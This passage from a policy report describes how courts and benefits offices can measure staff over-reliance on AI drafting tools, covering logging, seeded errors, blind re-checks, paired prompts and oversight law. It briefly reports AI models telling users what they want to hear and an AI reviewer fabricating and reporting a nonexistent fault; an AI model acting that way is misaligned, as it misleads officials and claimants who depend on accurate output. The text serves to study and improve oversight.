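2. **She asks a neutral question.** She names the jurisdiction and the type of claim and asks when the time limit starts and what can restart it, without mentioning which side she favours. Judge Braswell's instructions for her own collection of court rules make a good model: answer only from a rule, cite it every time and say so if you don't know. Blanchard and colleagues list an explicit statement that no data exist among the signals that change people's behaviour, but doubt that assistants will volunteer one.

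3. **She asks for both sides.** In two new conversations, with the same wording, she requests the strongest argument for the supplier and the strongest for the café. She keeps confidential material out of any tool that the court has not approved for it.

4. **She opens every source.** She finds each case and statute in the court's legal database, reads the passage, checks that it is still in force and records where it is. If she can't find support for a statement, she removes it.

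5. **She returns to her note.** She writes down what she has changed and why. If the model has persuaded her that the email is irrelevant, she should be able to point to a passage of law that says so.

6. **The judge decides before reading a draft.** He reads the main papers, including the email, and the clerk's list of facts and open questions, but not yet her conclusion. He then tells her the outcome and his main reasons. This makes him an independent second reader on the point that matters most. In a case with higher stakes, a second clerk who has seen none of the output could answer the same question.

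7. **The clerk drafts the order.** The tool may now help with structure and wording, the kind of task towards which the Pakistani course steered judges. She copies names, dates and quotations from the file herself.

8. **She checks in both directions.** First she traces every factual statement in the draft back to the file. Then she goes through the file's list of documents and asks whether the draft deals with each one that matters. The second pass would catch a draft that never mentions the email.

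9. **The judge reads the final version and signs.** The filing system should refuse an order until the clerk has confirmed the checks and the judge has approved that exact version, because a review procedure is no use if someone can post a draft without it, as happened in Judge Wingate's chambers. The court keeps the note, the prompts and the answers with its internal papers.

Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. A careful clerk would do much of the reading and source-checking anyway, so the extra work is mainly the note, the second set of requests and the comparison. This might add half an hour for a simple order. A court can time the sequence on a few closed cases. If the checks take more time than the tool saves and the orders are no better, the clerk should draft that kind of order without the tool.

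## Measuring reliance after deployment

A trial measures how staff work with one version of a tool and one set of rules, during weeks when they know they are being observed. All of these conditions change after deployment. The vendor updates the model. The government raises the limit for exempt gifts from €1,000 to €1,500, but the assistant keeps giving the old figure. An officer who learned to use the assistant for letters starts asking it which claimants look suspicious, a task the trial never covered.

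Attention also fades, though most of the evidence covers minutes rather than months. It can fade sooner than the half-hour limit Bainbridge described. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload got worse after ten minutes. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The performance of officials who review AI drafts may decline faster or more slowly, so an office has to collect its own figures.

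Use can also change within weeks. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined during the pilot. Use was higher at sites that dealt with clients quickly than at those that managed long-term cases. A few "super users" emerged where staff took part in training and colleagues supported one another.

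Falling use is hard to interpret. In interviews for Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), some caseworkers said they forgot the chatbot existed. Others preferred official websites or feared that the chatbot's rules were out of date, and wanted every answer to show when it was last updated. Forgetting a useful tool may cost clients money, but checking an official website is a good habit. The pilot can't show which mattered more. Its headline 40% improvement in accuracy appears to come from the separate randomised experiment, so nobody knows whether clients in the pilot got better answers.

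### What to log

An office can measure reliance only if it keeps the right records, and some police departments have not kept them. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, drafts police reports from the audio an officer's camera records. In July 2025 EFF, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep its drafts after the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had said the company wanted to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports that officers had written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for a disclosure that each one contained.

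EFF opposes police use of such tools, but California's legislature shared its concern about the missing drafts. SB 524 became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report and to record who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) now describes a setting, off by default, that stores original drafts.

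A reviewer needs to compare the first draft with the final text to tell whether the model or the officer introduced an error, and whether the officer changed anything. But California's minimum doesn't include the prompt. Officers can dictate or type extra details for Draft One to work into its text, and the software records that they did so but not the details themselves. A reviewer therefore can't tell how far the officer's own view of the incident shaped the draft.

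A benefits office that wants to measure all three errors would need to log:

- the official, the case and the task
- the prompt and any files the official uploaded
- the first output, with the versions of the model and of the manual it searched
- the sources the official opened, and when
- the official's own provisional note, if the office requires one
- the final text, the decision and the time it took
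- any change to the tool's settings or safeguards

The version numbers let the office connect a rise in errors with an update. The log should include settings because managers can weaken a safeguard without telling the people who rely on it. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) reports that some agencies turned off the features that identify AI-written reports.

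A log can show that an official opened a source, but not that she checked it well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, which raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. When the model was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, doctors adopted the right answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When the model was wrong and the doctor's first answer was right, 35% kept their answer if they thought a source supported the model's, compared with 92% otherwise. Doctors who already found the advice convincing may have been more likely to think its sources supported it, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

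These logs contain private details about claimants and a detailed record of how each official works. The office should limit who can read them and tell staff what it records. Officials who fear that clumsy prompts will count against them may switch to a chatbot on their own phones, which the office can't monitor.

### Two figures that mislead

Once it has a log, an office can easily calculate its override rate, the share of drafts that officials reject or correct. A manager may take a steady rate as proof that staff are checking. Two invented offices show why it isn't. Each handles 1,000 drafts and overrides 60 of them:

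| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are wrong | 50 | 200 |
| Drafts that staff override | 60 | 60 |
| Overridden drafts that were wrong | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong drafts that staff approve | 5 | 155 |
| Share of wrong drafts caught | 90% | 23% |

Both offices have an override rate of 6%, and three-quarters of the overrides were justified in each. To see the difference between the offices, the manager has to check the drafts that staff approved. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, since the model may have improved or staff may have stopped reading the drafts.

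Requiring a minimum amount of editing makes the share of words changed a worse measure of reliance. Draft One lets agencies require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a draft's words before submitting it, and it counts moved words as changed. An officer can meet the requirement without checking any facts, and has to edit a draft even if it is correct.

Appeals and complaints are also a misleading measure, because people report only the errors they notice. Suppose an office makes 1,000 wrong decisions, 600 that underpay claimants and 400 that overpay them. Few people complain about receiving too much, so if one in ten of the underpaid claimants appeals, the office will hear of about 60 errors. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of denials of SNAP food benefits are incorrect. Error rates that high would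 be unlikely to persist if appeals revealed most mistakes and agencies learned from them.

### Re-checking a random sample

The office therefore has to look for errors itself. It can do so with four measurements, each suited to a different question:

| Measurement | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-checking of a random sample | Wrong decisions from any cause | Doesn't show the cause |
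| Seeded errors | Automation bias | Staff may recognise the seeds |
| Staff confidence compared with accuracy | Illusion of knowledge | Keen users are more likely to answer |
| Paired prompts with opposite leanings | Sycophancy, which feeds confirmation bias | Tests the model, not the person reading |

In blind re-checking, an experienced colleague decides a random sample of finished cases again without seeing the AI output or the original decision. The sample should include cases decided without the tool, because people also make mistakes without AI. In the United States, federal and state reviewers already audit a random sample of unemployment benefit decisions every quarter, so some offices would only need to record whether the official used AI.

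The sample has to be large enough to include rare errors. If 2% of decisions contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of 150 decisions contains none is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.5% of decisions contain a serious error, that chance drops to 53%.

An office that finds no errors in a sample may still be making some. If its true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 cases would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A clean sample of 300 therefore lets the office say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. For any clean sample, dividing three by the number of cases gives this approximate upper limit (3 ÷ 300 = 1%).

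Both calculations assume that the re-checker spots every error. If she spots only 70%, the chance of finding at least one error in the sample of 150 falls from 95% to 88%, and the limit after 300 cases with no errors found rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

If an office checks a larger share of its serious decisions than of its routine ones, it has to weight the results to estimate its overall error rate. Suppose it makes 200 decisions to cut payments and sends 1,800 routine letters. It checks 100 of each and finds five errors among the cuts and one among the letters. The unweighted error rate is six in 200, or 3%. But the results imply about 10 errors among all the cuts and 18 among all the letters, for a weighted rate of 28 in 2,000, or 1.4%.

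The office also needs a baseline to find out whether the tool still helps. Magesh and colleagues tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits in Colorado and for their former employers. Eight of the state's adjudicators worked on past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. Six quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

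The reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the agency's original questions by 54% to 31%, but they also preferred what the adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial, by 56% to 26%. They found no significant difference between drafts written with and without the tool. An agency that only compared its work before and after installing the tool might therefore have credited it with an improvement that also occurred without it. The adjudicators may have been unusually good, had more time than usual or taken more care because they were in a trial. Each comparison with the original questions used only about 100 pairs, and the tool used a small model from 2024 that could run inside the agency's own systems. An office can make a similar comparison by switching the tool off for some staff in randomly chosen weeks and re-checking work done with and without it.

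### When the file is not enough

A re-checker who reads only the file can't see what is missing from it. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, measured how much this matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. There, 21 community health workers, who have three years of training and are not doctors, saw 660 patients in the first half of 2025. They wrote a care plan for each patient, received a language model's comments on it and revised it. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards graded both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

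For 59 of the patients, academic doctors graded the same plans from the written notes. The two kinds of review disagreed about how far the model had reduced the share of plans with an error:

| Who graded the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before AI comments | Change after AI comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, from the notes | 59 | 63% | −16 points |
| Doctors who had examined the patients | The same 59 | 93% | −4 points |
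| Doctors who had examined the patients | 450 | 64% | −1 point |

Only the 16-point fall is statistically significant. The laboratory results also gave little support to the review on paper. After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, which found one case, and 15 more for urinary infections, which also found one.

It is less clear which doctors were right. Much of the disagreement seems to be about extra treatment for patients with high blood pressure, which the academic doctors valued more highly. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the on-site doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that the treatment would work for them. The 59 patients were also a selected group, mostly cases where the on-site doctor had seen serious harm or a large change between the two plans, so the gap could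 be smaller among typical patients.

Even so, a study of the notes alone would have found a clear benefit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports meaningful reductions in clinical errors at clinics in Nairobi, as judged by doctors who reviewed the records. That finding may be correct, but the Nigerian results are a reason to have it confirmed by someone who has seen the patients.

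The same study contains an example of a misleading override rate. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed only 34% of them. That low rate does not seem to reflect careful selection, because the researchers estimated that the health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away. The exact figures are uncertain because another model sorted the recommendations and the doctor's plan was not always right. In one case, the model advised confirming that a malaria test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

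For part of its sample, a benefits office could do what the doctors on site did. The re-checker could ring the claimant, or listen to the interview recording instead of reading the AI's summary. A police supervisor could watch the footage. Twenty such checks a quarter can reveal facts that never reached the file, though they won't give a precise error rate.

### Seeded errors

Re-checking finds wrong decisions but doesn't show how often officials catch the tool's mistakes. An agency can measure that by planting errors in the tool's output. Airports have long tested screeners in a similar way. Their threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software shows at once whether it was a fake. EU rules require extra training for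 screeners who miss too many of the fakes.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether these scores reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items. They compared four years of scores from a European airport, covering 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners, with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real items through the checkpoint. Screeners who spotted more of the fake images also found more of the real items. But they did better on the fakes, so a screener who spots 90% of the inserted images should not be expected to find 90% of real weapons.

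An office can do the same with AI drafts. Say it plants 40 errors over three months and the officials catch 28. The catch rate is 70%, but with only 40 seeds the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 82% (the 95% interval). If re-checking the saved first drafts shows that the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the office can estimate how many errors get through:

10% wrong × 30% missed = 3% of all items

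Of 1,000 drafts, 100 would be wrong, and staff would catch 70 of those and approve 30. Because the catch rate is uncertain, wrong drafts that staff approve could make up anywhere from about 1.8% to 4.5% of all drafts.

As in the original trial, the seeds have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. In the example, officials might have caught 19 of the 20 seeds that were wrong sums but only nine of the 20 that were omissions. If four-fifths of the tool's real mistakes are omissions, officials will catch only about 55% of all its mistakes, and 4.5% of items will go out wrong. The blind re-check can test this estimate. If it finds many more errors than estimated, the seeds were too easy or officials are adding mistakes of their own.

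Staff may also learn to recognise a seed instead of the problem it stands for. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 inserted images and judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had put the threat in a bag. Staff may also remember images that are repeated. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to know the pictures.

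If an agency turns on Draft One's version of seeding, the software adds absurd sentences to the draft, such as one about a spy ring of "highly trained squirrels", and officers can't submit the report until they remove them. This may make officers look at every paragraph, but they can find the squirrels without comparing the draft with what happened. A better seed would be a plausible error, such as the wrong street for a traffic stop. EFF also reports that a software bug let officers get around the safeguards on at least three occasions.

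But a realistic planted error can cause harm if it gets outside the test. Airport software removes the fake image once the screener has responded, and the screener must then inspect the real bag again. An office can plant errors in copies of closed cases, with test numbers that the payment and mailing systems reject. If the office uses live files, the system has to hold each case until the official has responded and then restore the original draft. One person should keep a list of the planted errors and account for each one daily. Officials also copy text into emails, as happened with the invented football match in the West Midlands, so the office needs to tell them quickly that an item was a test.

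The results are much better for judging an office than for judging a person. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 inserted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people rather than chance. If a low score has consequences for someone, experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images. An officer who handles 20 drafts a day, 2% of them with planted errors, sees about two such drafts a week and would need nearly a year to reach 100. Staff should know that the office plants errors, but an officer who fears a penalty may look for those errors instead of reading the drafts.

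Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. People find targets more easily when they appear more often, and one purpose of the airport system is to keep screeners alert. An office that plants errors for one month and then stops can't assume that its catch rate will hold. The tests may also lead people to dismiss real problems. A screener who raises an alarm and learns that it wasn't a planted image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe, and an officer who queries a draft and hears that it wasn't a test may approve it without resolving her doubt.

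### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Surveys are the cheapest way to find out what officials believe about a tool, but asking only whether they like it reveals little about whether they should rely on it. In Nigeria, health workers said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care, and reported a mistake by the model after only 0.5%. They had to write an explanation for each mistake they reported, which probably discouraged reporting. When they left the study, ten of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the model's advice had contained errors.

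The Colorado adjudicators were partly right about the tool. All eight found it useful and half thought it saved time, but it cut the average drafting time by only four seconds, which could be due to chance. Two of them said it often helped them find new topics to ask about, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it. Two people are too few to draw conclusions from, but an office can use opinions like theirs to decide what to examine.

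To detect an illusion of knowledge, the office has to ask officials for a belief it can check. When an official finishes a case, she can record how likely she thinks the decision is to be right. The office then compares these estimates with the results of the blind re-check. If officials were 99% sure of each of 120 sampled decisions, they should expect about one error. If the re-checkers find 12 errors, the officials were far too confident.

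The office can also ask officials what share of the tool's mistakes they think they catch. A team that says 90% but catches 70% of the seeded mistakes has overestimated how well it checks. A five-minute quiz without the tool can test whether officials think they know rules that only the tool has been supplying, provided they say how sure they are of each answer before they see the result.

The people who answer a survey about AI use may not be typical. In a survey by GSA, the agency that manages US government buildings and purchasing, weekly users of its AI chat tool made up 9% of staff but 22% of respondents. Routinely asking officials about a random sample of finished cases avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on who volunteers.

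### Paired prompts

Officials' leanings can also influence the tool's answers, and the office can test this without involving any staff. It takes 50 real requests from the log, removes the names and writes two versions of each that differ only in the view they express. One might say, "I think this gift is undeclared income," and the other, "I think this gift is exempt." The office enters each version in a new conversation with the same settings and documents. Two people then record what each answer concludes, without knowing which version produced it.

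Models can give different answers to identical wording, so the office also has to send one version of each request twice. Suppose the conclusion changes in 12 of the 50 pairs with opposite leanings (24%) and in three of the 50 pairs with identical wording (6%). The officer's stated view then seems to account for about 18 of the 24 percentage points. This figure is rough, because with 50 pairs the 24% alone could plausibly be anything from 14% to 37%. The office should also count the arguments on each side, because an answer can lean towards the user without changing its conclusion.

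This test is easy to repeat whenever the vendor updates the model, and it can show at once whether the model has become more agreeable. But it measures only the risk from the model. To learn how often officials add to that risk, someone can read 100 random prompts from the log and count those that reveal a preferred answer.

It also doesn't show how officials read an answer. To test that, the office can compare groups of officials instead of prompts. It gives everyone the same closed file and the same balanced AI answer. Half, chosen at random, also see a colleague's note that the claimant seems dishonest, and the other half see a note that he seems honest. If the first group cuts the payment much more often, the notes have influenced how officials weighed the same evidence. This exercise is a suggestion based on the experiments with Dutch officials, and a small office might have too few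 people to get a clear result.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

All these measurements depend on someone knowing the right answer. If the person re-checking the work learned the rules from the same assistant, or shares her colleagues' suspicion of claimants who deal in cash, she will approve the same mistakes. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) warns that people who monitor medical AI may miss errors because of automation bias and the fading of their own skills.

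Having two reviewers re-check the same cases separately helps to estimate how many errors both have missed. If the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, including ten of the same ones, the second has found half of the first one's errors. If she also finds half of all errors, there are 30 in total. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. But this works only if the reviewers miss errors independently. If they have the same blind spots, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. At least one reviewer should therefore come from another office or from a group that advises claimants.

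Using a second model to check the first is quicker, and *Large language models require a new form of oversight* suggests investigating it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes how the developer of one AI system tried this. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks reported no problem during most of its silent failures. A daily review by a language model found real faults, including a fabrication, but the reviewing model had faults of its own and once reported a problem that didn't exist. The most productive method was to have a person look at the system's output as a user would, for half an hour a week. This is one developer's experience with one system, but any office could try the weekly check without spending much time on it.

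### How often to measure

The measurements take different amounts of work, so they don't need the same timetable. At half an hour per case, re-checking 150 decisions takes 75 hours, or about two weeks of one person's work. A large office might do that every quarter, and a small one might spread it over a year. Seeds work best when a few are added at a time, continuously. Paired prompts should be run after every change of model, along with some tasks from the original trial, which allow a direct comparison with the tool's earlier performance. When the rules change, new tasks are needed because the old ones would count an answer that is now wrong as correct.

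The office should also decide in advance which results it will act on, since it is easy to explain away a bad figure after seeing it. Its thresholds have to allow for chance. If officials catch 28 of 40 seeds in one quarter and 20 of 40 in the next, the rate has fallen from 70% to 50%, but with samples this small the drop could still be chance. The office could plant another 40 before concluding that staff have stopped checking. It shouldn't wait for a second sample if even one person has lost their home because of a wrong decision.

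## Who must monitor, and what to do when a failure is found

An office that measures reliance this carefully is, for now, mostly doing so by choice. None of five prominent sets of rules expressly requires an office to find out how often its staff accept wrong output:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What they ask for | Must anyone measure reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but not yet applicable | Trained overseers who can override the system, monitoring, logs | No |
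| US memorandum M-25-21 | Instruction to federal agencies | Testing, monitoring, training and assessment of users | Not expressly |
| US federal courts' interim guidance | Advice, issued in July 2025 | Independent verification of AI output | No |
| UNESCO's guidelines for courts | Voluntary principles | Human oversight, tools that can be audited | No |
| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | Advice, first issued in 2023 | A check for accuracy by the judge, who stays responsible | No |

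### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias but requires only modest safeguards against it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on that output. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

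The same article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could read that word as a demand for evidence. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't easily fit such a requirement. Technical standards that might have settled what counts as proof are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on suppliers' quality management.

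The office that uses a high-risk system has its own duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions
- suspend the system if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights, and inform the supplier and the regulator
- report serious incidents immediately
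- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months
- tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them

The monitoring duty concerns the system, so an office might meet it by recording faults and complaints without ever learning whether its staff catch errors. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If a claimant discovers a mistake after a year, the office may have no record of the output the officer saw.

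None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding benefits or assisting judges. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An office could therefore buy a system in 2029 that had not changed since 2027 and still have months before Article 14 applied to it. Few language models stay unchanged for that long, but it is unclear which updates count as significant.

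A related duty applies today, though the same regulation softened it. Offices must "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An office that runs a course and never tests whether it worked would seem to comply.

Many uses will stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. The Commission issued *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and its page *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts:

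| High-risk | Outside the category or exempt |
|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | Transcribing a hearing |
| Drafting decisions in small claims | Building a chronology from the evidence |
| Selecting precedents to fit the facts and suggesting how they apply | Searching case law by keyword |
| Proposing text based on the outcomes of similar cases | Improving the style of a judgment the judge has written |

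Some of the uses in the right-hand column are risky too. If a chronology leaves out an email that restarts a time limit, a judge who relies on it may never learn that the email exists. Tools that benefits offices use to assess eligibility are high-risk, and the European Commission includes even a tool that checks who qualifies for a health screening before invitations are sent. The classification depends on what a system is intended to do, so it is harder to say how the rules would treat a clerk who asks an ordinary chatbot to summarise a docket, as happened in Mississippi.

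### Rules in the United States and for judges

In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which directs federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* lists seven, including testing before deployment, continuing monitoring with periodic human review, and "training and assessment" of the people who use the output. An agency could assess those people by planting errors in their work, but a quiz at the end of a course might also satisfy the requirement.

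Agencies had a year to document compliance and must disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. These requirements give outsiders something to check, but only if an agency has classified its AI as high-impact.

That classification is partly circular. In the definition quoted by the National Law Review, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. An agency whose staff make the final decision may conclude that its AI only supports them and needs no special testing. If the staff accept almost everything the AI produces, its output is a principal basis in practice, but the agency would have to test the staff to know this. The boundary already matters in government hiring, where the federal personnel office took the view in August 2026 that AI that supports the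 evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

The memorandum doesn't bind the courts. The federal judiciary circulated its own interim guidance at the end of July 2025, days after the flawed Mississippi order, cautioning against delegating decisions to AI and asking users to verify all AI output independently. In England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name and should check AI output before relying on it. The guidance there also recommends against using chatbots for legal analysis. In late 2025, UNESCO published guidelines with fifteen principles for courts everywhere, including human oversight and auditability, but no court has to adopt them.

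A judge can follow all this advice and still not know how well it works, because even if she checks every AI draft, she cannot count the errors she misses.

### Whether anyone checks compliance

Published audits so far offer little evidence on how much officials rely on AI. In September 2026 an inspector general concluded that the US Small Business Administration needed an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency could make all three changes without learning whether its staff catch AI errors, although it does need to identify its high-impact uses before it can test them.

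In Britain, national policy relies mainly on voluntary principles. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people who work with or on public-sector AI, with a focus on local councils' services for children with special educational needs. Interviewees described council staff secretly pasting case notes into public chatbots. They also said there was a lack of standard definitions and measurements. Earlier research the team reviewed found that public bodies used impact assessments and audits only sporadically. The study can't show how common secret use is, because it interviewed only 17 people, recruited largely through professional contacts. But even a little secret use weakens an audit, because the auditor will examine only the tools the council knows about.

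Record-keeping rules may also hamper later investigations. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports US National Archives guidance that exempts AI used for "personal convenience" from the usual retention rules. An officer who asks a chatbot to explain a rule for her own benefit might reasonably think the exemption covers her, and then decide a claim based on the answer. An office that wants to trace its failures should keep such exchanges anyway.

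### The case against relying on a human check

The British government's communications service has criticised the idea behind most of these rules. It developed Assist, a generative AI tool used in more than 200 government organisations, and in 2025 published what it had learned as *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*. The hidden risks are mundane and go unnoticed until they cause a crisis, such as an analyst copying AI text into an urgent briefing without checking it against official sources.

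The toolkit compares disclaimers to a "may contain nuts" label. Few people read them, and a user who has ticked a box promising to check the output may still not have time to do it. Putting a human in the loop also fails if that person lacks the time, expertise or authority to challenge the AI. In one scenario, a manager called Sarah, whose training was optional, has to check an AI's scores for job applicants. She changes nothing because the scores and the reasons given for them sound plausible, and she assumes that her organisation wouldn't offer an unreliable tool.

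The toolkit traces Sarah's failure to her employer's decisions as well as her own. The employer chose the tool, made the training optional and let her review count as quality control. This is a useful correction to policies that hold only the user responsible. But Sarah's case, like the toolkit's other scenarios, is a thought experiment. The scenarios help an office imagine what might go wrong, but the office still has to measure whether those failures occur.

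In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies may do harm, because an agency can justify using a faulty tool by pointing to the person who supervises it. When the tool fails, the blame falls on a caseworker who had little chance of catching the error. Green wants agencies to first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

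Defenders of oversight can reply that it works under some conditions, as the trials of the traffic-light rating for doctors and the Stanford assistant for law students suggest. Both groups had more help than a warning on a screen, and researchers measured the results. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea", but he is objecting to untested oversight, not to oversight itself.

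Green could accept most of this, since he asks for that kind of evidence. The remaining dispute is over what an agency may do while it has none. Waiting has a downside, because the existing service also makes mistakes, as the audit of California's debt judgments showed. It seems reasonable to let staff use a tool for rewording letters while the office measures the results, and to demand evidence first where an error could deprive someone of income. Green's claim about legitimacy is plausible but harder to assess, because a review of policies can't establish that agencies would have rejected the same tools without an oversight rule.

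### Evaluation as a legal duty

American law may already require such evidence. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) starts from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. To decide what procedures the Constitution requires before the government takes away a benefit, courts weigh the person's interest, the government's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss under the current procedure and the likely value of further safeguards. An agency that has never measured its errors can only guess at the risk of a wrongful loss and the value of further safeguards.

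Measurement would let a court, or the office itself, weigh the work a safeguard takes against what a family loses when it goes without benefits. In a hypothetical example, an office using an AI assistant denies 200 claims a month, and blind re-checking suggests that 40 of the denials are wrong. In a trial, a second reader who spends 20 minutes on each denial catches half of the wrong ones. This safeguard would take about 67 hours a month and prevent 20 wrongful denials, or a little over three hours for each one prevented.

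Ho and colleagues cite Michigan's automated fraud detection system, which accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong 93% of the time. The system was not generative AI, but it shows how many people an agency can harm before individual lawsuits hold it to account. They also argue that evaluation is feasible, citing the US tax agency, which has long assessed its telephone help lines and continued to do so as it added machine assistance.

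Evaluation would supplement the right to appeal, and *Mathews* itself judged procedures by how they work in cases in general. These points answer the objection that due process protects individuals and that a low error rate doesn't help the person wrongly denied. A more serious difficulty is that Ho and colleagues are proposing how courts should read the law. They acknowledge that the duty to evaluate is only implicit in *Mathews* and that agencies have neglected it as a result.

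### When the office finds a failure

None of these rules specifies how an office should correct decisions that a faulty tool has already affected. The following procedure is a proposal based largely on what went wrong in Mississippi and the West Midlands.

Monitoring needs a named owner with the authority to stop a use of the tool the same day, and a deputy for when the owner is away. The owner should not be the person who bought the tool or whose savings target depends on it. Staff also need to know whom to tell. In the West Midlands, the chief constable wrote that he first heard about Copilot four months after the search.

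The owner agrees the thresholds before deployment. A benefits office might choose these:

| What the office finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| One wrong decision that cost someone their home or all their income | Pauses that use the same day |
| The same error in two cases | Pauses that kind of question and searches for more cases |
| Staff catch fewer than 60% of seeded errors | Adds a second reader while it plants more |
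| A safeguard or the log has been off | Pauses every use that depended on it |

A pause in using the tool should be as narrow as the failure allows, because work without the tool may be worse, as it was on average for the Los Angeles caseworkers. Questions that officers can't answer without it should go to a specialist during the pause.

Suppose a re-checker notices that the assistant still gives the old €1,000 limit for exempt gifts, six months after it rose to €1,500. The owner pauses questions about gifts, preserves the logs and tells the vendor. The log contains 90 questions about gifts between the two limits, but payment records show 140 such gifts, so officers decided 50 cases without asking. Some officers may have learned the wrong figure from the assistant earlier and applied it from memory. The office therefore has to review all 140 cases, not just those in the log, using people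 who work from the current manual and haven't seen the original decisions.

When the office corrects a document, the new version should carry its own date and a note of what changed and why. The original should stay on file with "withdrawn" on every page, so that nobody cites it by mistake. The Mississippi court did neither of these things. The office also has to trace copies of the error in other documents. In the West Midlands case, an email and the commander's plan also contained the invented match, so correcting only the final report would have left the error in both.

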